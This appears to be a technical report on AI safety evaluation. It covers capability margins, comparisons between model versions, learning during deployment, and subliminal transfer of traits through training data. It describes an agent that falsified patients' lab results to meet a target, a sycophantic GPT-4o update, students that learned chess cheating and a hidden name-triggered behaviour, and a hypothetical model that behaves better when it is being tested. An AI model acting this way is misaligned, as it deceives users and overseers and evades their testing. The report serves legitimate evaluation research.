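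These results suggest that a base model needs a much larger margin than one with competent post-training, because most of the easy improvements have not yet been made. They are weaker evidence that a finished model needs only a small margin, because METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and left several obvious techniques untried. The tasks were also not especially dangerous, and OpenAI had presumably worked harder on everyday skills than on those an attacker would want, so the attacker's skills may have more room for improvement. On the other hand, METR had spent only a day or two on instructions for the base model, so the jump from 5% to 30% may overstate the improvement.

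### Scaffold gains in 2025 and 2026

Scaffolds have become much more elaborate since then, and their effects still depend on the task and the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the results of 18 models that a public leaderboard had run in more than one scaffold. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to one designed for the test gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Most specialised scaffolds improved accuracy on average, though some did so only by using much more computing. Switching to a specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, but it made every model cheaper and more accurate on a test of scientific programming.

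*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports smaller differences in accuracy. The researchers ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Switching scaffolds changed each model's success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically clear. The number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. All three scaffolds were general-purpose coding programs, which may be why the success rates were closer than in the comparisons with specialised scaffolds.

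Lower cost can itself make a model more dangerous, because an attacker can afford more attempts. How much this helps depends on whether a new attempt differs from the ones that failed. Wallace and colleagues used a simple formula for this when they estimated the 367 attempts mentioned above:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, k is the number of attempts, and α describes how much each new attempt adds. Suppose p is 1% and a cheaper scaffold lets the attacker try 100 times instead of once. If the attempts are independent, α is 1 and the chance of success rises to 63%. If the model keeps making similar mistakes and α is 0.5, the chance is only about 10%.

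An assessor cannot use the hundredfold saving as a compute-equivalent gain, because it compares the cost of running a model and gives no information about extra training. The saving also depends on which scaffold was the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues add that the specialised scaffolds may be fitted too closely to their own tests to work as well elsewhere, and that the data from their study cannot be used to measure how quickly scaffolds are improving. To find a model's maximum ability, they recommend running it in several scaffolds and keeping the best result. An assessor should not use a gain measured on one model as the margin for another.

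### A margin based on time horizons

An assessor who lacks direct evidence about future improvements can start from the overall pace of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

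If g is the number of months until the next assessment and d is the doubling time, the expected growth is:

growth factor = 2^(g/d)

For a gap of six months, the growth factor is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. If an assessor decides that a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous, the highest result that leaves enough room for growth before the next assessment is 40/3.2, or about 12.5 hours.

| Time until next assessment | Growth factor | Highest acceptable result |
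|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 22 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 13 hours |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 4 hours |

A model measured at 20 hours today is well below the danger threshold, but if the next assessment is six months away, it is projected to reach about 64 hours by then. The developer could add protections now or test again within three months.

The growth factor is more reliable than the time horizons it multiplies. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A change of that size would still leave the six-month limit between 11 and 14 hours. However, a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.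 Allowing for both sources of error would lower the six-month limit to about 5.5 hours. If the assessor sets the danger threshold using the same tasks and human times, part of the error in those times cancels out because it affects both the threshold and the limit.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For a model near 2 minutes, a margin of 3.2 may be too small, because a slight improvement could take it to 30 minutes.

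The horizons come from software tasks, so they cannot provide a margin for biology. Kinniment and colleagues also say the capabilities are getting harder to measure, which makes precise limits less trustworthy for the strongest models.

### Why the trend is a poor guide to one model

The 3.6-month trend compares new models with older ones. A new model usually benefits from new pre-training, more data and a larger training budget, whereas a revision starts from existing weights. Over two years the trend implies about 100-fold growth, and better scaffolds and fine-tuning alone are unlikely to produce that much from one set of weights.

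The trend also largely leaves out the effects of revising a model. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most of the models in its earlier results in the same scaffold. That is sensible for comparing models, but the trend therefore cannot show how much a better scaffold would improve any of them. The trend could also be too low for a particular dangerous task, because a specialised scaffold or a small amount of expert training data might quickly improve one skill while the model's general ability stays the same.

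A developer can get better evidence by taking a model it tested a year ago, applying today's best scaffold and post-training, and running the old tests again. If the model's time horizon was 2 hours at release and is 3.5 hours now, it has grown by a factor of 1.75 in a year, or about 1.3 in six months. With a danger threshold of 40 hours, the six-month limit would then be about 30 hours instead of 13.

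One old model is not enough to rely on, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another. The developer should repeat the exercise with several models and use the largest gain when it needs a worst case. The retest should cover dangerous tasks as well as ordinary ones, because the two kinds may improve at different rates. The trend-based limit is still appropriate for a planned successor, which will have new weights.

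### Whether testing can set an upper bound

A model may fail a test only because the testers used the wrong instructions, tools or training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat every measurement of dangerous capability as a lower bound. On this view, no amount of testing can prove that a model is safe to release. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated gpt-oss, partly because they had few examples of some skills and none of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software.

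That is logically correct, but developers deciding whether to release a model usually need only a reasonable estimate of what certain people could do with it within a certain time, not a limit on what anyone could ever do. They can make the estimate more cautious by giving their testers advantages that those people will lack. The gpt-oss team had OpenAI's own training software, a large budget and data that would take expert knowledge to assemble. If testers with all of that cannot get a model to do something, a skilled individual working alone probably can't either.

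The argument is weaker for well-resourced actors, who may have comparable staff and better private data. It is also weaker when the testers are outsiders with limited access. METR could use only OpenAI's fine-tuning service on GPT-4, so someone who stole the weights could have tried more than METR did. A few testers may also miss an approach that one of many thousands of users finds.

Testers also lose their advantages over time. Methods spread, computing gets cheaper, and private scaffolds can become public, as Claude Code's did by accident in March 2026. An assessor can estimate how long a lead will last. Suppose testers get a time horizon of 20 hours from the coding assistant, while skilled customers can get only 10. If better methods multiply the customers' time horizon by 1.75 each year, customers will reach 20 hours in log(2)/log(1.75) years, or about 15 months. Until then, 20 hours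 is a reasonable upper estimate of what those customers can achieve.

Strong testing and a safety margin therefore partly substitute for each other. If testers have already used a method that customers will discover next year, the margin does not need to cover it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer may also need less margin if it monitors how people use a hosted model and can block risky changes. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, and people may keep improving its copies for years, so its margin needs to last beyond the next assessment.

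## Comparing successive versions from the same developer

A safety margin allows for the ability a model may gain after testing, but a successor's tendencies can also change. Repeating every test for every release is expensive, and releases are frequent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT. Developers would save a lot of work if they could reuse some of a predecessor's safety results for its successor. Whether they can depends on how much official releases differ and whether the developer's tests are large enough to detect the differences.

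### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early comparison that drew wide attention, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

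GPT-4's apparent decline between March and June came from a change of format. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test accepted only bare code. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, the success rate was 52% for the March version and 70% for the June version. Many readers had taken the first version of the paper as evidence that GPT-4 had become less able, but the essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that only its behaviour had changed. The new format would still have caused a problem for customers who fed the answers straight into other software.

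The mathematics result also depended on the choice of questions. The first version of the test contained only primes, and the March model called nearly every number prime while the June model called nearly every number composite. The essay added 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30 and found all four models about equally bad. Chen and colleagues then made half of their own questions composite and still found that accuracy fell to 51.1%. The results probably disagree because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and many of those have obvious factors such as 2 or 5, which the March model could spot. The June model had also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

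The safety results moved in different directions for the two models. GPT-4 answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. With a well-known jailbreak added, GPT-4's rate fell from 78% to 31%, but GPT-3.5 still answered 96%. An assessor who had tested only GPT-4 could not have safely assumed that GPT-3.5 had improved too.

Behaviour can also change and then change back. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 3 preserved every test embedded in Python code, Haiku 3.5 removed every one, and Haiku 4.5 preserved them all again.

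### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI already used in reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the cause.

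The new version's results on the standard tests of ability and behaviour looked good. Safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please people. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

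OpenAI could reverse the release because it still had the old version. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the harm, and began restoring the earlier model on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and public notes on the known limitations of small updates.

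Developers comparing any two versions of a model need to test the combined update, because tests of each part can miss how the parts interact. They also need some open-ended testing by people, because a fixed set of tests covers only the problems its designers thought of.

### Whether newer versions are safer

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents break rules to reach a target. In one of their 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Each model ran every scenario twice, once with instructions that demand the target and once with instructions that only stress its importance, for a total of 80 runs. A panel of AI judges scored each run from 0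 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as a violation.

The researchers compared nine successors with predecessors released in 2025. The last column gives the change in percentage points with a 95% interval. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true change.

| Family | Versions | Old rate | New rate | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
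| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax | M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
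| Qwen, large | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

Violations fell in five successors and rose in four, but only the increases in Grok and GPT are clearly larger than sampling error. The average severity score clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro, so those three improved in one respect. The results are good evidence that a successor can be worse than its predecessor, but only weak evidence of how often that happens.

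*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) studied four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. An automated search developed attacks against each model and kept the best one for each of 288 combinations of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra ran the search three times per model. An attack counted as successful only if a judge model classified the answer as harmful and not a refusal.

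| Generation | Success of plain harmful requests | Success after the search | Answers that were not refusals, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7 billion weights) | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

Every search against Gemma 3 succeeded more often than every search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But with three runs per model, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, so Mitra does not claim statistical significance. The models also grew with each generation, so the results cannot separate the effect of size from that of other changes. A larger judge confirmed only 34 of the 46 "harmful" labels it rechecked.

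Changes between Gemma versions varied widely by type of harm, which the totals do not show. The success rate for cybercrime was 47% in Gemma 2, 83% in Gemma 3 and 2% in Gemma 4. For misinformation, the figures were 17%, 80% and 53%. Gemma 4 was the safest model overall but did much worse than Gemma 2 on misinformation.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 380,800 programs written by 32 models. In all seven families, the newest models wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. But some of the newest proprietary models were worse than their predecessors at avoiding memory and integer errors. A developer who compares only total scores could miss such a regression, so the paper recommends comparing versions by type of weakness.

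*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) is the largest study by number of human ratings. It collected 82,256 ratings of eight models' answers to the same 726 hostile prompts, half of which included images. The attack success rate rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% between two versions of Mistral's Pixtral, and from 39% to 34% between two Qwen models.

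The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often, which may account for part of their increase. The exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. The paper's text gives a success rate of 4.3% for text-only attacks on GPT-4o, but its results table gives 30%. The two generations were also rated in separate rounds, with 17 raters in the first and 12 in the second, so differences in the raters' strictness could look like differences between models.

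### Why some studies find stable families

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and reached the more reassuring conclusion that, for the generations they tested, one version gives a reasonable picture of its family. On prompts about demographic groups, Llama models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.12% of toxic prompts, while their refusal rate on harmless prompts rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%. Qwen models refused few harmless prompts in every generation. However, the study compared few generations, and the differences between families were not statistically significant.

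One explanation is that their test was too easy to reveal a change. If every version of Llama gives almost no unsafe answers, the test cannot distinguish a robust version from one that a stronger attack would defeat. In Mitra's results, the gap between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 grew from about 6 points with plain requests to 15 points after the search for better attacks.

The studies also use different standards of stability. A model family can change by less than it differs from other families and still change enough to affect a release decision. In the nine pairs that Li and colleagues tested, the correlation between old and new violation rates works out to about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Claude's rate stayed near zero and Gemini's stayed high. GPT's rate more than tripled, but GPT-5.5 still had one of the lowest rates among the successors.

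*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. Among open-weight models, size and release date were the main factors associated with safety. This suggests that a newer model will be somewhat safer on average, but it does not rule out setbacks in particular families, such as Gemma 3.

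A predecessor's result is therefore a useful forecast for its successor, especially if the developer's training methods have changed little. Mitra suggests that adding image input may have disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, though Gemma 4 also accepts images and did best. A forecast can help a developer decide where to test most thoroughly, but it cannot replace the successor's own result.

### A procedure for comparing two versions

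Software engineers use regression testing, rerunning a fixed set of tests after each change to check that nothing has broken. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It recommends a small set of tests, covering important cases and past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, its instructions or its main documents change. The tests are meant to catch problems such as weaker refusals or new factual errors, while allowing harmless changes in wording.

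A fixed test set makes versions comparable, but it becomes less informative as developers correct the failures it covers. Old attacks can also fail against a new model for reasons unrelated to its general safety. Attacks that Mitra developed against the other three Gemma generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. New searches against Gemma 3 reached a 33.7% success rate, so replaying only the old attacks would have badly underestimated the risk.

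*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed regression set and a fresh set. The developer also has to run the predecessor on the fresh set to tell whether the successor got worse or the questions got harder. If the fresh set comes from an attack search, the developer should apply the same search effort to each version.

As in tests of fine-tuned copies, both versions need the same settings, scaffold, scoring code and judge. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that learn to predict how an environment will change, found that revising the test software altered individual results even though the weights stayed the same. The judge should preferably come from another developer. In the study by Li and colleagues, three of the four judge models found violation rates in their own runs that were 2.5 to 5 percentage points lower than those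 the other judges found.

If the successor will be used with a new scaffold, the developer should test it in both the old scaffold and the new one. Comparing the two models in the old scaffold measures the effect of the new weights. Comparing the successor's results in the two scaffolds measures the effect of the scaffold change, and its result in the new scaffold shows what customers will get.

The developer should then count how many outcomes changed as well as comparing the totals. Abbas and colleagues define this share as

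D = share of requests x for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

where g gives the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. Two versions can have the same violation rate but fail on entirely different requests, in which case D will be high even though the totals match.

The direction of each change also matters, and D does not measure it. Li and colleagues compared small and large models from the same family, and in each of the two families 14 of 80 outcomes differed, giving a D of 17.5%. The larger gpt-oss model was worse in 10 of those cases and better in 4, while the larger Qwen3.6 model was worse in 1 and better in 13. D also does not count changes within a type of outcome, such as an answer that becomes more dangerous, so the developer still needs to score the content.

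Some outcomes will differ even if the model stays the same. To measure this noise, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from one version before comparing versions. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the March and June versions. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the change between versions was not noise.

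### How many scenarios a comparison needs

Suppose a developer tests each version on its own set of 40 independent scenarios. The predecessor commits violations in 4 of them (10%) and the successor in 8 (20%). The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary between samples, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.1 × 0.9/40 + 0.2 × 0.8/40) ≈ 0.079

where p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates and n is the number of scenarios per version. The 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −5 to +25 points. The successor could be far worse than its predecessor or slightly better.

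To plan a larger test, the developer can choose its power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power, the number of scenarios per version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes a sample of 7.84 × 0.25/0.01, or about 200, from each version. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this kind of calculation.

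Running both versions on the same scenarios reduces the number needed. Some scenarios tempt almost any model to break the rules, and with separate sets one version may get more of these by chance. With a shared set, both versions face the same temptations, so only the scenarios where their outcomes differ affect the estimated change. If w is the share of scenarios in which the successor did worse and b the share in which it did better, the standard error becomes

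√((w + b − (w − b)²)/n)

The table shows how many shared scenarios a developer needs to detect the same rise from 10% to 20%.

| Successor worse, w | Successor better, b | Outcomes changed | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 8% | 26% | about 200 |
| 14% | 4% | 18% | about 130 |
| 12% | 2% | 14% | about 100 |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | about 70 |

In the first row, the two versions' violations are unrelated, so pairing does not help. In the last row, the successor repeats every old violation and adds new ones, and pairing cuts the number by almost two-thirds. Successive versions of a model will often fall between these extremes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores, which would let readers see how much pairing helped.

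Li and colleagues found that pairing changed the conclusion when comparing Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.6-27B. The models' separate intervals overlap, at 48.7% to 76.2% for Grok and 30.0% to 57.5% for Qwen, but the paired difference is 19.1 points, with an interval of 5.2 to 32.9, so Grok was clearly worse on this test.

These formulas assume that the scenarios are independent, but several wordings of one question are not, because a model that fails on one will probably fail on the others. If the results for two versions of each scenario have a correlation of 0.6, 80 runs give as much information as 80/1.6, or 50, independent ones. Li and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole scenarios, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions. That paper also cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to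 60% too small.

### Showing that a successor is no worse

A small test will often miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference does not establish that two versions are equally safe. The change for Kimi K2 was only 1.2 points, but its interval extends to a rise of 15 points. A developer who wants to carry over an old result should set the largest acceptable rise before testing and check that the whole interval lies below it. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a behavioural shift as a change larger than a chosen threshold, and that threshold depends on the measure and the use.

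MiniMax and Gemini Pro would pass with a limit of 5 points, based on the figures from Li and colleagues. Grok and GPT clearly got worse. The results for Kimi, GLM and both Qwen models are too uncertain to decide. Claude Opus appears to pass, but its interval is too narrow because the method cannot resample violations that never occurred. Even with no violations in 40 scenarios, the true share of scenarios that produce a violation could be as high as 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%.

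If both versions have a true violation rate of 10% and the limit is 5 points, the developer needs about 560 scenarios per version for an 80% chance of passing such a test. If both versions are tested on the same scenarios and only 6% of outcomes differ, about 190 are enough.

Checking many types of harm separately also makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed and a developer runs 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *evalci* can adjust for the number of comparisons, but the adjustment makes real regressions harder to detect. For serious harms, it is better to skip the adjustment and use new scenarios to repeat any test that raises an alarm, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed regression.

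Suppose the developer of the coding assistant compares it with its successor on the original 500 harmful requests and 500 new ones, with a limit of 2 points.

| Test set | Fulfilled by old version | Fulfilled by successor | Newly fulfilled | Newly refused | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression set | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −0.4 (−1.2 to +0.4) |
| Fresh set | 10 | 35 | 30 | 5 | +5.0 (+2.7 to +7.3) |

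The successor passes the regression set but fails the fresh one, perhaps because its training covered the old requests too closely. The developer cannot apply the old refusal result to the successor and should look for what the 30 newly fulfilled requests have in common. The developer then adds those requests to the regression set and will need another fresh set for the next version.

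## Assessing models that keep learning or help train their successors

Comparing a model with its successor works well if each version stays the same long enough to test, which would not be true of a model whose weights kept changing while people used it. A related problem arises when a developer trains a model using data, code or judgements produced by its predecessor, because the new model can inherit faults that the developer's tests missed in the earlier one.

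### Learning during use

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing after release. Each suggestion that a customer accepted or rejected could slightly adjust a coding assistant's weights. After six months of these adjustments, customers would be using a model that nobody had tested.

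Unlike further training, memory and document retrieval do not change a model's weights. An assistant that recalls a user's name is reading stored text that the surrounding software adds to its input. If that text causes harm, someone can delete it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights.

Text stored in an agent's memory can change its behaviour. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which notes from past tasks, harmless in themselves, turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For example, instructions for igniting something may be fine in one setting but dangerous in a home. Assessors should therefore test an agent with a realistically full memory as well as an empty one.

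In January 2026, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the leading deployed models did not learn from their conversations. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI collected feedback, trained a new version and released it as a separate update. The Initiative thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for such models. It also said that developers disclose little about how often they update their models, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a given product still works this way. An assessor should ask the developer whether any weights change between named releases, how often, and on what data, because a model retrained every night on user feedback raises nearly the same problem as one that learns continuously.

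The Initiative describes three ways in which a test result could go out of date:

- The coding assistant learns about exploiting software flaws from security researchers with legitimate questions, so the capability result becomes too low.
- Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have good reasons. A model that learns from their satisfaction gives way more and more easily.
- The model comes to behave more cautiously when questions are formal and systematic, as they are in many tests.

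These scenarios are hypothetical rather than observed in a deployed system. The scenario about refusals is the most plausible, because fine-tuning on harmless data already weakens refusals and OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings may have helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

### Proposals for a model with no fixed version

The Initiative suggests four responses and acknowledges that none is fully developed. One is a limit on drift, with a new evaluation if the model moves too far from the version that the developer tested. With h again as the measure of harm, M₀ as the tested model and Mₜ as the model after t updates, the limit L requires that

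h(Mₜ) − h(M₀) ≤ L

The comparison has to be with M₀, not with last week's model. If the share of harmful requests that the coding assistant fulfils rises by 0.3 percentage points a week, it will never exceed a week-to-week limit of 2 points, but after 26 weeks it will have risen by 7.8 points.

The distance between a model's old and new weights is easy to calculate but is a poor guide to safety, since a small targeted edit such as abliteration can remove the model's refusals. Behaviour is more relevant, but Bakman and colleagues prove that two models with identical answers can respond differently to the next update. A drift limit can therefore show that a model has changed too much but cannot guarantee that the next update will be safe.

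Another proposal is to keep detailed logs of what the model learned. Logs would help investigators trace a fault, but training data can transmit a trait without showing any sign of it, as the experiments below demonstrate. The developer should also save copies of the model regularly, to find out when a fault appeared and return to an earlier version.

The Initiative also proposes keeping a model's safety behaviour in stable parts, separate from the parts that learn. At present, learning and safety training change the same weights. A developer could confine learning to a LoRA adapter, which would make it easy to undo. That would not protect the model while the adapter was in use, because LoRA fine-tuning also weakens refusals. An output filter is a better example of a stable part, though it can only stop harms that are visible in the output.

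The last proposal, continuous certification, would have regulators monitor the model throughout its use instead of approving it once. Frequent testing produces frequent false alarms. A daily test on fresh questions with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Requiring failures on two consecutive days would reduce that to about one, but would delay the response to a real problem by a day.

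### Keeping tests out of the training data

Another problem with continuous testing is that the model may learn from the tests. If it updates on every conversation, the tester's questions become training data, and the model may get better at passing tests without becoming safer.

The simplest remedy is to copy the current weights, turn learning off in the copy, test it and delete it. The assessor should also run a second copy with learning switched on, have simulated customers argue with its refusals for the equivalent of several weeks, and then test it. Testing the first copy measures the model as it is now, and testing the second gives some idea of how it is likely to change.

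Neither copy passes anything back to the model in use, but that model could still learn from similar conversations with real users how to recognise tests. Scoring a sample of real conversations, with suitable privacy protections, would help reveal any gap between its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.

### How traits pass through unrelated data

Developers often use one model to write training examples for another. Removing harmful examples seems an obvious safeguard, but Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can pass through examples that have no apparent connection to it. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment:

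1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it that it loves owls.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers.
3. Discard any output that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a "student", which is a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. Fine-tune a control student on numbers from a model without the trait.
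5. Ask both students neutral questions, such as which animal is their favourite.

Cloud and colleagues found that students could pick up misalignment as well as animal preferences, and that code and written reasoning could also transmit traits. In one of the replication's strongest results, about 78% of a Qwen student's answers about politicians named Donald Trump, compared with 0.06% for the control. Inspecting the data would probably not have revealed the problem. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers from a teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones, it did barely better than chance.

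This probably happens because the same weights affect both the numbers a model writes and the animals it prefers. If teacher and student start from the same weights, adjusting the student to match the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different base models mostly failed. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

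Traits more worrying than a liking for owls can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat at chess, then trained students on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. A tester who did not know the trigger could easily miss this behaviour. The amount of transfer depended heavily on the setup. Several experiments trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone.

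The strongest objection comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, subliminal learning was strongest with medium-sized LoRA adapters and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. One student model produced "wolf" 50.4% of the time when tested with its training instructions but only 12.9% with no instructions, close to the original model's 8.9%. Subliminal learning may therefore be a bigger risk for people who fine-tune with LoRA than for a developer that trains all the weights of a successor. Nief and colleagues could not study the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

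Models also grade answers during training, and grades alone may be enough to pass on a trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small models write made-up syllables or numbers and trained them on scores from a judge model that favoured a certain animal. The small models never saw text from the judge, yet in 17 of 48 settings their preferences measurably shifted towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small. A fairly typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

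A developer can reduce these risks by using a teacher or judge from a different model family, though Draganov and colleagues' result suggests this will not always work. The developer should also record which models supplied data or scores, and test the successor for any known faults in those models. These tests should use the same instructions as in training.

### What researchers have measured over several rounds

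Most of these experiments cover a single step from teacher to student. The few that follow a trait over more steps suggest that the outcome depends heavily on whether each round starts from the original model or from the previous round's weights.

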